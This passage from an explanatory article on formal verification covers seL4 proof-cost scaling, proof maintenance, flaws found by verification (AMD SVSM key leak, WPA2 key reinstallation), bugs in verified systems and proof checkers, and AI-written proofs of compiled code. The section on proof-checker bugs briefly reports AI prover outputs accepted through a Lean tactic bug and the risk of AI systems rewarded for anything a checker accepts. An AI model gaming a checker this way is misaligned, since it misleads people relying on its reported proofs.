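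A high count also doesn't make up for a weak specification, such as the one that let a midpoint function always return x. For seL4, the ratio nearly tripled mainly because the team proved more properties. That is a real gain, but readers have to look at the theorems to know it.

### What happens when a specification doubles

Anyone planning a proof wants to know what it will cost. The seL4 researchers looked for patterns in their own records and found three:

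- The length of a function's specification grows in proportion to the length of its code.
- The effort of a proof grows in proportion to its length.
- The length of a proof grows roughly with the square of the size of the statement it proves.

The third pattern requires the most work. Matichuk found it in 15,018 lemmas (intermediate theorems) from six Isabelle projects, four of them parts of the seL4 proof. He measured the size of a lemma's statement by counting the distinct definitions it uses, directly or indirectly. He measured the length of its proof by adding up the lines of every lemma it relied on within the same project.

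A count suggests why the growth is quadratic. Suppose the toy engine has 30 hypercalls and must maintain two properties. Each hypercall must preserve each property, which takes 60 proofs. If both numbers double, to 60 hypercalls and four properties, the engine needs 240 proofs, four times as many.

Matichuk fitted a curve to each project. For the proofs of seL4's basic invariants, with x as the size of the statement, it is:

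*lines of proof ≈ 0.04325x² − 4.399x + 100.4*

For x = 400 this gives 6,920 − 1,760 + 100, or about 5,260 lines. For x = 800 it gives 27,680 − 3,519 + 100, or about 24,260. At 10,000 lines per person-year, the effort would rise from about half a person-year to 2.4. The same calculation for two other parts of the seL4 proof gives different numbers:

| Part of the seL4 proof | Lines at x = 400 | Lines at x = 800 | Growth |
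|---|---|---|---|
| Basic invariants | 5,260 | 24,260 | 4.6 times |
| Match between the two upper specifications | 3,730 | 13,010 | 3.5 times |
| Integrity | 660 | 3,190 | 4.9 times |

In each case, doubling the length of the statement roughly quadruples the length of the proof. But at x = 400 the invariants take eight times as many lines of proof as integrity, so a curve from one project is a poor predictor of absolute proof length in another.

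The relation also supports Amazon's split. Two unrelated statements of size 400 would need about 10,500 lines of proof in total, less than half of what a single statement of size 800 would need. Amazon avoids the extra proof by keeping the scheduler out of the engine's specification. This advantage disappears if a property spans both halves, and Matichuk notes that kernels are hard to divide because their features share data structures.

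These curves fit finished proofs better than they predict the length of new ones. Some lemmas refer to large definitions that their proofs never use, so Matichuk left those definitions out of the count, which is possible only once a proof is finished. With that correction, the curves account for 73 to 94 percent of the variation in proof length, but without it the figure for seL4's confidentiality proof falls to 15 percent.

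Klein and colleagues also cite a wider study of Isabelle's public archive, in which the quadratic relation held well for only about 50 of some 200 entries, though software proofs were prominent among the best fits. No universal formula is possible. A program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem takes a few lines to specify, but proving that it never finds one is as hard as proving the theorem. All this data comes from proofs that people guided by hand, so the effort per line may be quite different for the AI systems that began writing large program proofs in 2026.

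### Which changes break which proofs

A proof still takes work after it is first completed. Klein, Matichuk and colleagues wrote in their *Proof Engineering* slides (2015), "Verification is fast, maintenance is forever." Bourke and colleagues found that maintenance became the dominant activity on seL4 over time.

How much a change costs depends on how far it reaches, and the number of edited lines is a poor guide. With contracts of the kind Amazon uses, the cases look roughly like this:

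| Change | What someone must prove again |
|---|---|
| A function's body changes but its contract stays the same | That function |
| A contract changes | That function and possibly every caller |
| The engine gains a hypercall | The new hypercall, against every existing property |
| An invariant changes | Every hypercall, against the new invariant |
| A tactic or Isabelle itself changes | Nothing new in principle, but any proof script may fail |

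Suppose Amazon wanted the toy engine to let two guests share a frame. The code for this might be short, but it would break the engine's rule that every frame has exactly one owner. The team would have to replace that rule with one like "if guest g's table maps a page to frame f, then g is among f's owners" and prove that all thirty hypercalls preserve it. The call that frees a frame would also need new code, since one owner might leave while the other stays.

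Bourke and colleagues report that around 2012 the seL4 repository contained about 390,000 lines and 22,000 human-stated lemmas, and a full check took eight hours. An engineer who improved an early definition might wait hours to learn what the change had broken. The team therefore built a cache that records which definitions and theorems each lemma depends on. If none of them has changed, the lemma must still be provable, so the tool can skip its proof while the engineer works on something else.

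The cache cannot guarantee that the old script still works, because a tactic may now find different facts and proceed differently. So the team also reran the whole proof every night. It found step-by-step versions of its tactics useful for locating failures. Amazon's engineers can step through crush in a similar way.

Amazon's half-hour laptop check allows faster feedback than that, though much of the gain may come from newer hardware. In other projects, the company has built the prover into its development process. Amazon Science's *How to integrate formal proofs into software development* describes a system that reruns the prover as soon as a programmer checks in new code and reports whether the code still meets its specifications. For new features, the team behind the authorization engine also proves first that the new specification is backward compatible with the old one, then that the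 new code satisfies it. The added proof catches a specification that drops an old guarantee, which a proof about the code alone would not.

Saidi promised that Amazon would maintain the Nitro proofs, but does not explain what happens if one fails shortly before a release. Amazon could delay the release, or it could ship the code and repair the proof later, but until then the theorem would describe an older version of the engine. Even a nearly complete proof would not show that the new code is correct, because the failed lemma may concern that code and may have failed because the code is wrong.

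### A leak in AMD's software

The most direct benefit of verification is the bugs that people find while doing it. By the time the seL4 team began verifying its C code, students were already using the kernel and testing had uncovered 16 defects. Verification uncovered another 144. Most were simple programming mistakes, so more testing might have caught some of them.

VeriSMo's developers found a subtler problem in SVSM, a security module that AMD was developing. Recent AMD processors can run confidential virtual machines, whose owners do not have to trust the hypervisor. The processor encrypts the guest's memory and keeps a table of who owns each frame. Inside the guest, a small security module runs with more privilege than the guest's operating system and holds secrets such as encryption keys. VeriSMo and SVSM are both modules of this kind written in Rust, but AMD was developing SVSM without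 formal verification.

The module has to protect its secrets even if the guest's operating system and the hypervisor are both hostile and work together. Suppose the module keeps a key in frame 500, and the operating system's page 3 is in frame 503. Zhou and colleagues describe this attack, here with invented frame numbers:

1. The operating system asks the module to make page 3 shared, so that the hypervisor can use it. The module agrees and marks the page as no longer private.
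2. The hypervisor changes its tables so that page 3 now leads to frame 500, where the key is.
3. The operating system asks the module to make page 3 private again. The module checks that page 3 belongs to the operating system, accepts the frame behind it and grants access.
4. The operating system reads page 3 and obtains the key.

The module checked the request while holding a lock, but the check relied on the false assumption that a page that had been shared could not contain a secret. The hardware detects the problem only when the module next tries to use its own page for frame 500, and by then the key may be gone.

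The fix is to clear the page after accepting it and before giving the operating system access. This resembles the requirement to scrub frame 812 before guest B receives it, except that here the attacker chooses which frame comes back. In VeriSMo's proof, the instruction that grants access has a precondition about the memory behind the page, and Verus could not prove that precondition without the clearing step. Zhou and colleagues reported the flaw to AMD in early May 2023, and AMD fixed it. COCONUT SVSM, a successor that reused much of AMD's code, still contained the flaw early in its development.

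Rust's memory safety did not prevent the bug, because every pointer was valid and the module had permitted every access. A test would have caught it only by including a malicious hypervisor that changed the relevant table between two ordinary requests. People usually think of such a test only after they have understood the bug. To complete the proof, the team had to consider everything the hypervisor might do between the requests.

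Attacks on finished systems also provide some evidence. In a US military research programme, professional attackers received full control of a Linux virtual machine on an unmanned helicopter that ran seL4. According to Klein and colleagues, they could not break out of it or disrupt the rest of the system, although the same team had successfully attacked earlier versions of the programme's vehicles. One team's failure is weak evidence of security, but the attack tested the whole machine, including parts that the proofs assume to be correct.

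### Permission to write faster code

Proofs can also be worth the effort because they allow faster code. Programmers often avoid aggressive optimizations in critical code because the result is too hard to review and a mistake could be disastrous. A proof that the fast version meets the same specification as the simple one largely removes that reason for caution.

Amazon's clearest example is digital signatures on its Graviton2 processor. John Harrison verified an optimized version of the algorithms in HOL Light, the proof assistant he created, and *Isabelle/HOL* reports that the new code improved performance by up to 94 percent. The speed came from the optimization, but the code was so delicate that Amazon would not have deployed it without a proof, and there were too many inputs to test exhaustively.

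The encryption routine AES-XTS followed the same pattern. Its main loop handles five blocks of data at once and arranges the instructions to suit modern processors. AWS judged it too complex for manual review to guarantee its correctness, so engineers developed the code and the proof together. The verified authorization engine, which went into production in early 2024, behaves the same as its predecessor but makes decisions three times as fast. VeriSMo showed no such gain, but it performed about as well as a comparable module in C, so the proof did not require slow code.

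Formal verification is unusually worthwhile for cryptography. Cryptographic specifications are short and rarely change, so the proofs need little maintenance, and every server runs the code constantly. Verifying two standard algorithms in Amazon's cryptographic library took experienced engineers about nine person-months, according to *Formally Verifying Industry Cryptography* (2022). A hypervisor's specification is much larger and changes with every new feature, and verifying it brings no speed-up comparable to that for cryptography. The benefit is mostly in preventing breaches. Amazon can estimate the likelihood and cost of those breaches but cannot count how many it has prevented. *Formally Verifying Industry Cryptography* recommends reserving proof for the most critical threats to a system, and acknowledges that engineers cannot rank those threats by formal methods alone.

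## Defects found in verified software

The failures found in verified software have come from errors in the specification, the unverified code around the proof, the verification tools, or the proved code itself. Errors in proved code would most weaken the case for verification, but they have been very rare.

### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, the first study of its kind. Each prototype keeps copies of data on several servers. IronFleet's developers used the automatic verifier Dafny, and the other two teams used Coq.

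Fonseca and colleagues read the code and specifications, then ran the servers with a tool that imitated a bad network and a bad disk, for example by duplicating packets and cutting writes short. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the others. They spent more than eight months on this, searching in particular for errors in the protocols that keep the servers consistent. The 16 bugs they found lay here:

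| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification let a server carry out a repeated request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Unverified code between the proved part and the network or disk | 11 | Verdi discarded its old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk |
| Proved protocols | 0 | |

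No bug contradicted a proved property of a protocol, but nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code made servers crash or hang. In Verdi, a client could also make the server execute two commands instead of one by putting a line break inside a request.

A bug in IronFleet's build tool, a small script, let programs pass without being verified. IronFleet's package contained a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed on startup. The build tool read the verifier's first message, which listed no errors, and skipped the next one, which reported the crash. It then marked the program as verified and built it. It would have done this for any program, including one with a false assertion.

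One of the 11 bugs is harder to classify. A Verdi server ran out of stack memory when another server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. Coq had generated the failing function from verified code, but Fonseca and colleagues attributed the bug to the runtime because Verdi's proof does not cover stack memory. That is fair, since the theorem remains true, but the distinction may not matter to a user whose server has crashed.

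For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems, including etcd and Cassandra. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in protocols, and each system had at least one protocol bug. The researchers warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. But they give a good reason for finding no protocol bugs in the verified systems, because a proved property can fail only if the code has a bug and a second bug, in the specification or the verifier, hides that particular bug.

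### Random programs against a verified compiler

Three small systems are not much evidence. Compilers allow a tougher test, because a computer can generate as many test programs as anyone has time to run. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, did this with a tool called Csmith:

1. Csmith writes a random C program that prints a single number computed from its variables.
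2. Several compilers translate the program, and the tester runs each result.
3. If the printed numbers differ, at least one compiler is wrong, and the one in the minority is the likely culprit.

This works only if the C standard gives the program exactly one meaning. Most of Csmith's complexity comes from avoiding the 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in the standard.

Over three years the team reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert, the verified C compiler described earlier, crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

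However, CompCert's errors were all outside the proofs. Six were in its unverified front end. One of these made the compiled program evaluate `-1 <= (1 && x)` as false, although the expression is always true because the right-hand side is 0 or 1. Two more came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor, which did not limit a certain instruction field to 16 bits. CompCert put −44,432 in that field, where the minimum is −32,768, and the assembler caught the mistake.

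Csmith found many errors in the other compilers' middle stages, which optimize the program, but none in CompCert's proved middle stages after about six years of processor time. CompCert attempts fewer optimizations than GCC or LLVM, which probably explains part of the difference, but the result is still strong evidence for verification. CompCert's main developer responded to the front-end bugs by extending the proofs to part of the front end.

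### A sorting function that returns nothing

Specification errors are harder to find by running programs, because the code may do exactly what the specification requires. Suppose the contract for a sorting function demands only that the output be in ascending order. This function meets it:

`return []`

If a sorting function's contract requires only that the output be in order, a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The proof is trivial because an empty list has no two elements in the wrong order. The function still passes if the contract also requires every output element to occur in the input. Requiring the output to be as long as the input rules out this function, but another could return [1, 1, 1] for the input [3, 1, 2]. The contract needs to require that each value occur exactly as often in the output as in the input.

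A contradictory precondition, which is a risk in the engine's long contracts, can do even more harm. Suppose the sorting contract applied only to lists whose first element is both smaller and larger than the last. No list can meet that condition, so any function would satisfy the contract, even one that erases the disk. Logicians call such a contract vacuous. An impossible postcondition is less dangerous because nobody can complete the proof, so the author soon notices the mistake.

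These mistakes are common. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), in which AI agents audited a benchmark for verified programs in Lean, lists 80 problems in the benchmark's reference specifications. One specification for an encryption exercise shifts letters the wrong way, so it describes decryption. Another is missing a pair of parentheses, so a function that should swap upper and lower case can return its input unchanged. A third lets a function drop duplicates, much like the weak sorting contract. Some require a result of negative length, which no program can return.

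A specification can also be correct for only some inputs. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports on security software that AI agents wrote and verified in Ada/SPARK, a language with a built-in verifier. One program implements FrodoKEM, a key-agreement method meant to resist quantum computers. FrodoKEM comes in several sizes, but the specification applied the smallest size's bit-packing rule to all of them. Every proof succeeded, and the smallest size passed its tests. The developers found the error only when they compared the larger sizes' output with published examples of correct output.

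### WPA2, attacked after a security proof

A theorem can also be true and sensibly stated but leave out the step that an attacker uses. WPA2 is a standard for encrypting Wi-Fi traffic. In 2005 Changhua He, John Mitchell and colleagues proved that its handshake keeps the session key secret and that each side knows whom it is talking to. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published a way to decrypt traffic that contradicts neither result. Against a phone, it works like this:

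1. The phone and the access point agree on a session key. The access point sends the third of the handshake's four messages, and the phone installs the key and sets its packet counter to zero.
2. The phone confirms with the fourth message. The attacker blocks it.
3. The phone starts to send encrypted packets. The access point has received no confirmation, so it sends the third message again, as the standard allows.
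4. The phone installs the same key a second time and sets the counter back to zero.

The key and the counter together determine a stream of bits, and WPA2 encrypts a packet by flipping each bit of data where the stream has a 1. After step 4 the phone uses the same streams again. Suppose a stream starts with 10110010. The attacker knows that the first packet began with 01000001, which the phone sent as 11110011. A later packet, encrypted with the same stream, begins with 11110000. The two encrypted bytes differ only in their last two bits, so the original bytes do too, and the attacker can work out that the later packet's first byte was 01000010 without learning the key.

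The model used in the 2005 proof omitted key installation. Changhua He, John Mitchell and colleagues wrote the proof by hand, but a proof assistant would also have accepted it, because it contained no errors. Manufacturers fixed their devices by preventing them from reinstalling a key already in use. In 2020 Cas Cremers, Benjamin Kiesl and Niklas Medinger published a machine-checked analysis of WPA2 with these fixes, using a model that includes the counters and repeated key installation.

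### Proofs that nobody ran

A recent dispute concerns libcrux, a Rust cryptographic library from the company Cryspen. Cryspen has verified many of its core modules with F*, a language that passes proofs to an automatic solver. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) presents thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code, including a byte-order mistake that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Another of the nine disabled a security check on digital signatures. Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software (2026), found that the check was in the source but had no effect, and Cryspen fixed the defect in March 2026.

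The other four were in specifications and proofs. One is a rounding error, which Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) explains in detail (CE Labs is its name for Cryspen). To divide by N and round to the nearest whole number, a program can add N/2 before dividing, then round down. One function in the standard for ML-KEM, another quantum-resistant method, divides by 3,329, so the specification correctly adds 1,664. Its counterpart divides by a power of two, but the specification still adds 1,664. If the divisor is 2 and the input is 0, the specification gives 1,664 / 2 = 832, but the right answer is 0.

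The Rust code computes the right answer, but its specification is wrong, so the two do not match. Nobody noticed because the build settings made F* accept the proof connecting them without checking it. The default settings also skipped another proof, which relied on the false claim that numbers up to 4,095 fit in a single bit. Cryspen's documentation listed that module as fully verified.

An honest attempt at the proofs would have failed, because the code contradicts the definition. Symbolic Software is wrong to argue that completing them would only have shown the code correct against a wrong definition. Not running the proofs was therefore a worse mistake than the wrong constant.

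Just before these specification errors became public, Cryspen's chief research scientist, Karthikeyan Bhargavan, wrote in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code, and that every change to the repository must be reverified before Cryspen accepts it. Symbolic Software searched the same repository and found no setting that ever switched on the slow checks. Bhargavan also writes that in nine years, the developers of HACL*, an older verified library that Firefox and Linux use, twice found bugs in its specifications, and that users more often found bugs in the unverified C code around it.

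Kobeissi and Cryspen were in an open dispute by then, so neither is a neutral source on the other's conduct. But anyone can check the rounding error by hand, and the shipped code was correct in both cases where Symbolic Software describes ML-KEM specification errors.

In *Verification Facade*, Kobeissi (2026) also reports the same types of failure in AWS's verified cryptographic library, although the two projects differ considerably in how they document the scope of their proofs and run them automatically. The paper describes places where Cryspen's translation from Rust to F* changes what the code means. Amazon has to trust a similar link between Rust and μRust.

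### Attempts to break the proved code

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a blogger's April 2026 test of whether an AI system could find flaws in lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents had written and verified in Lean. One of the library's main theorems is that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, for files under a gigabyte. The blogger removed all the theorems and documentation so that the attacking agent would not know the code was verified. The agent then ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of mutated inputs, for about 19 hours and more than 105 million executions.

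The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it crashed the code that reads archive files, which nobody had verified. It also found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, which allocates 24 + n bytes for an array of n bytes. A 156-byte file can specify n as 2^64 − 1. The sum then wraps around to 23, so the runtime allocates 23 bytes and tries to read far more data into them. This is the same kind of overflow as in the midpoint function from the background section, but it affected every Lean program that allocates such an array.

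The clean result is partly due to Lean as a programming language, which prevents most memory errors even in code without proofs. The fuzzers also looked only for crashes and memory errors and did not check whether the output was correct.

seL4 has had much longer for its errors to show. Its developers "have observed no bugs in the verified parts of the code", *Isabelle/HOL* reports, though they still test the unverified parts and some assumptions that they cannot formalize. This is the developers' own account, and behaviour that the specification wrongly permits would not count as a bug in this sense. It is still a remarkable record for a kernel whose source code has been public since 2014.

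### Errors in the proof checkers

Proof kernels have bugs too, and AI systems have become good at finding them. Between late July and mid-September 2026, Lean's developers fixed at least eight soundness bugs, which let someone prove a false statement. Five appear in the August release notes from Lean (2026) and three in the September notes. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean, and OpenAI's internal models found the three in the September notes. One of those three was another overflow, in a 32-bit counter, and exploiting it required at least 18 gigabytes of free memory.

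The best-known case began on 25 July, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous statement about whole numbers. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, explains in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026) that Lean's kernel had failed to check one argument in a certain kind of type definition. The independent checker nanoda did check that argument, but an older version of nanoda had an unrelated bug, and the false proof relied on both bugs. Lean's developers had a fix an hour after the formal report. They now urge anyone who checks proofs from untrusted sources to keep the second checker up to date as well.

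The September bugs all needed specially constructed input, which a team checking its own work is unlikely to write by accident. They matter more when someone has a reason to cheat, or when an AI system is rewarded for anything the checker accepts. Unproved theorems can also be accepted without an attack. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) found that an older bug in a Lean tactic had let them pass without the usual warning. At least three proofs that the AI prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had claimed on standard benchmarks depended on that bug.

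Users can also choose to weaken the kernel's protection. Lean has a tactic that runs compiled code and accepts the result as a proof step. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows that, for one text function, the compiled code and the logical definition gave different answers. The company used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The error was not in the kernel, and Lean lists the extra assumption when a user checks which axioms a proof uses.

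In 2015 Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu showed that Isabelle/HOL, the proof assistant Amazon uses, accepted certain circular definitions from which a user could prove any statement, even a false one. Its developers fixed the flaw.

### Checking the specification itself

The simplest check is to prove facts about the specification that ought to be true. For the sorting contract, an engineer could try to prove that [3, 1, 2] has only one permitted output. The attempt fails if [1, 1, 1] is also permitted. Proving that at least one real state satisfies the precondition rules out a vacuous contract. Fonseca and colleagues did a similar check on IronFleet's specification by combining it with the specification of a simple counter. They proved that a single request to add one could leave the counter at any value, because the specification allowed the same request to be executed more than once.

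Searching for counterexamples is often quicker than attempting a proof. Isabelle's counterexample tools try small values automatically and would find [1, 1, 1] almost at once. In *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalize statistical learning theory in Lean, AI agents tried to prove three false statements. The agents missed the errors in several rounds of self-review and responded to failed proofs with ever larger rewrites, until a person constructed counterexamples. *AI4SLT* recommends that people review every statement before anyone tries to prove it, and again when a proof keeps failing.

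Another way to find gaps in a specification is to plant bugs. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that disables random pieces of a program and runs the verifier again. If the proof still succeeds, the specification does not require the missing piece. In IronFleet, they disabled the detection of repeated requests by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. The tool needed between 18 and about 8,000 attempts on average to find such a change, depending on the function. Amazon could test its confidentiality theorem this way by deleting the step that scrubs a memory frame before reuse. Planting a false theorem tests the verification tools instead, and would have exposed the defect in IronFleet's build tool and the skipped proofs in libcrux.

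Fuzzing and comparison with other implementations can test the code outside the proof. Fonseca and colleagues' test toolkit detects 13 of the 16 bugs they reported. Testing also sometimes finds the same errors as proof. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes a bug in a Rust version of the SHA-3 hash functions for SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library. Some output bytes could be wrong when a program read the output in several pieces. The verification team found the bug while trying to prove the code correct, and SymCrypt's developers found it independently by comparing outputs.

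Independent reviewers can catch what the original team takes for granted, so Fonseca and colleagues want people who did not write a specification to write its tests. IronFleet's developers confirmed that their specification allowed a request to take effect twice but did not accept that this was a bug. They had promised "linearizability", a standard term for servers that behave like a single machine, and they understood the term to allow repeats. The reviewers thought most programmers using such a system would expect it to rule repeats out. The developers left the specification as it was and added a comment explaining what it does not cover.

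## Proofs written by AI about compiled programs

In autumn 2026, AI systems wrote millions of lines of proof about software that nobody had designed for verification. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), published on 22 October, describes how the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. On 10 November, Google DeepMind announced proofs about the encryption code of the messaging app Signal. Both sets of proofs are about machine code, so unlike Amazon's, they do not have to assume that the compiler is correct.

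### How a fuzz test becomes a theorem

Few open-source libraries have a formal specification, but many have fuzz tests, which Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs continuously. Each test has a harness, a short function that passes the fuzzer's mutated inputs to the library. Anthropic and its partner Theorem, a formal-methods company, used these harnesses as specifications.

Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe the resulting pipeline, OSS-Verify, before criticizing it:

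1. A compiler turns the library and its harness into one program for RISC-V, an open processor architecture. It also inserts runtime checks known as sanitizers, which stop the program if it misuses memory or does something that the C standard leaves undefined.
2. OSS-Verify combines this program with mathematical models of RISC-V and of a Linux process, and generates the theorem from them. No person writes any part of it.
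3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.

In words, the theorem is:

*For every input smaller than 64 MB, every response of the modelled operating system and every memory layout, the program exits normally.*

A fuzzer tries inputs one at a time, while this statement covers more than 2^500,000,000 of them. It can also cover more than crashes, because some harnesses compress the input, decompress it and stop with an error if the result differs from the original. Proving that such a harness never fails also proves that the compression is lossless.

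The sanitizers also have limits. The memory-error sanitizer surrounds each block of memory with a forbidden zone, and it can miss an access that jumps over the zone into another valid block. A theorem that relies only on these checks does not rule out such an access. Users also normally run builds without sanitizers, because the checks slow a program down. Lim and colleagues mention that the pipeline proves different builds trace-equivalent, meaning that their externally visible behavior is the same. If the ordinary build is among them, the result would also apply to it.

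A proof about machine code starts from a definition of what each instruction does. The repaired midpoint function, x + (y − x) / 2, could compile to three RISC-V instructions, with x in register a0 and y in a1:

| Instruction | Effect | With x = 6 and y = 11 |
|---|---|---|
| `sub a2, a1, a0` | a2 becomes y − x | 5 |
| `srli a2, a2, 1` | Shifts a2 right by one bit, which halves it and rounds down | 2 |
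| `add a0, a0, a2` | Adds that half to x | 8 |

The proof applies the three definitions in order and then uses the same arithmetic as before. Proofs about larger programs are much harder, partly because the compiler has removed most of the source code's structure. A proof about a binary may have to show that two registers never point to the same memory, or that a function returns to the code that called it.

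### What a stuck proof reveals

When Claude cannot finish a proof, some condition remains unproved, such as that an index is smaller than the length of an array. Either a better argument would prove the condition or some input violates it. If an input violates it, Claude patches the library, OSS-Verify generates a theorem for the patched program, and Claude proves the new theorem. The guarantee then covers only the patched library, so people who still run the old version do not have it.

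OSS-Verify found hundreds of bugs this way. Some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which a fuzzer is unlikely to reach. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). OpenNET reports that Anthropic also had Claude prove that the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib follows its published standard, a much stronger result than the absence of crashes.

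The main results cover 239 entry points, each with its own harness (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), or about 750,000 lines per entry point. OpenNET puts the proof for a program with 18,000 instructions at about 600,000 lines, or 33 lines per instruction.

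The ratio of proof to source code is larger still. Lim and colleagues count 4,002 lines of C in cJSON, a library for the JSON data format. If its proof has the typical length of 600,000 lines, there are 150 lines of proof for every line of C, compared with 23 for the original seL4 proof. But the cJSON proof establishes only that a test never fails, which is a weaker result than the seL4 proof that the kernel does exactly what its specification says. Much of the cJSON proof may not concern cJSON itself, because the compiled program also contains parts of the standard C library and the sanitizers' checks.

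Those parts recur in many programs. Lim and colleagues list reusing proofs about shared code and lowering token costs among future improvements. Tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, and AI companies charge by the token. Proving a library function again for each program is the kind of repetition that Amazon avoids with contracts.

### The second read

Lim and colleagues object that a fuzz harness shows only one way of using a library. Their example is a small invented library that reads a stream of bytes. A program opens the stream, reads from it as often as it likes and closes it. The read function should limit each request to the bytes that remain, but by mistake it limits the request to the total size of the stream. Suppose the stream has 64 bytes, numbered from 0 to 63, and a program asks for 40 bytes twice:

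| Call | Bytes left | What it should read | What it reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| First read | 64 | 0 to 39 | 0 to 39 |
| Second read | 24 | 40 to 63 | 40 to 79 |

The second call reads 16 bytes beyond the end. The library's fuzz harness reads only once after opening the stream, when the number of bytes left still equals the total size. The theorem about this harness is therefore true even though the library still has the bug.

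Lim and colleagues measured the share of functions each library offers that appear in its harness, for 29 of the libraries in OSS-Verify. The average was 22.1 percent, with cJSON at 6.5 percent and two libraries at zero. These figures make the gap look somewhat larger than it is, because a single call to a parser can run most of the code that handles hostile data. But even a harness that calls every function may call each in only one way.

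Lim and colleagues propose a different harness, which treats its input as a list of calls. Each pair of bytes selects an operation and an argument, and the harness skips calls that no correct program would make, such as reading from a stream before opening it. AI agents worked out which calls to skip from each library's code and documentation, and people reviewed the results. The new harnesses call 89.3 percent of the functions on average, and running them as ordinary fuzz tests has exposed new bugs.

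Lim and colleagues have published these harnesses as a challenge, and nobody has yet proved a theorem about them. A proof needs an invariant that holds after any number of calls, because the sequence of calls isn't fixed. Here, the invariant is that the current position never exceeds the size of the stream.

A proof about such a harness is supposed to cover "every well-behaved client", but the example harness that Lim and colleagues print does not. It computes the length of each read as a remainder after division by 64, so it never requests 64 bytes, a legal request that the original fuzz harness makes. It also stores the stream's size in one byte, which rules out streams of more than 255 bytes, and it never has two streams open at once, which Lim and colleagues count as a legal use. It would still catch the bug in the second read. But this program of about 50 lines was written to close gaps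 in a specification and has three gaps of its own, which suggests that reviewing hundreds of such harnesses will take real work.

### Signal's encryption code

*Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) presents AlphaProof Code, DeepMind's system of AI agents based on its Gemini models. The agents verified Signal's core cryptographic protections in Lean, down to the machine instructions. Human experts decided what to prove, and the agents proved it. The work took four weeks, according to *AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026). DeepMind says such work used to take expert teams years.

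Proofs about the protocol alone would not rule out mistakes in the code. For example, a protocol may require a new key for every message, but a program that fails to save the new key after an error will use the old one again. A proof about the compiled program can rule out this mistake if the specification forbids reusing keys.

EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that the proofs cover a small harness program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not all of Signal's library. Group chats are presumably outside them. As in OSS-Verify, the result concerns the calls that the harness makes. The property is different, however, because DeepMind's experts wrote down what it means for the messages to be secure, which is a far more demanding statement than that the program never crashes.

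Kohli and Chaudhuri put the length of the proof at over three million lines in the summary of their announcement, while EconoTimes gives about 6.5 million. The two figures may be counts of different things. Schock reports that people had to review only about 1 percent of the code base. If that means 1 percent of 6.5 million lines of Lean, it is still about 65,000 lines, or 13 times the length of the abstract specification that the seL4 team used for its information-flow proof.

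DeepMind also tested whether its specification was strong enough to exclude real bugs. It put two previously fixed bugs back into a separate copy of the code, and both times AlphaProof Code produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. Each proof shows that the model of the altered code violates the specification, so the specification does not permit that bug. A failed attempt to prove security would have been weaker evidence, because the agents might have missed the right argument. Two bugs are a small sample, though, and DeepMind knew about both in advance.

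DeepMind has published the proof files, according to Newzroom dot Africa's *AI agents produced machine-checked proofs* (2026). Outsiders could therefore put other old bugs back into the code and see whether the specification excludes those too.

### An x86 program and a whole kernel

Most people run the libraries from Anthropic's study on x86 or Arm processors, not on RISC-V. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what is apparently the first published machine-checked proof to cover a 64-bit x86 Linux program from start to finish. The security company Zellic and its partner V12 began the project in mid-September 2026 and published this result on 30 October. They used advanced AI models guided by experts.

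The program uses glibc, the usual C library on Linux, which chooses among several versions of some routines to suit the processor. On Zellic's machine, glibc's routine for comparing two strings has 316 instructions and 45 jumps. The equivalent in musl, the simpler library that Anthropic and Theorem used, has 14 instructions and four jumps on RISC-V. glibc compares strings before the programmer's code starts, so the proof had to deal with the complicated version.

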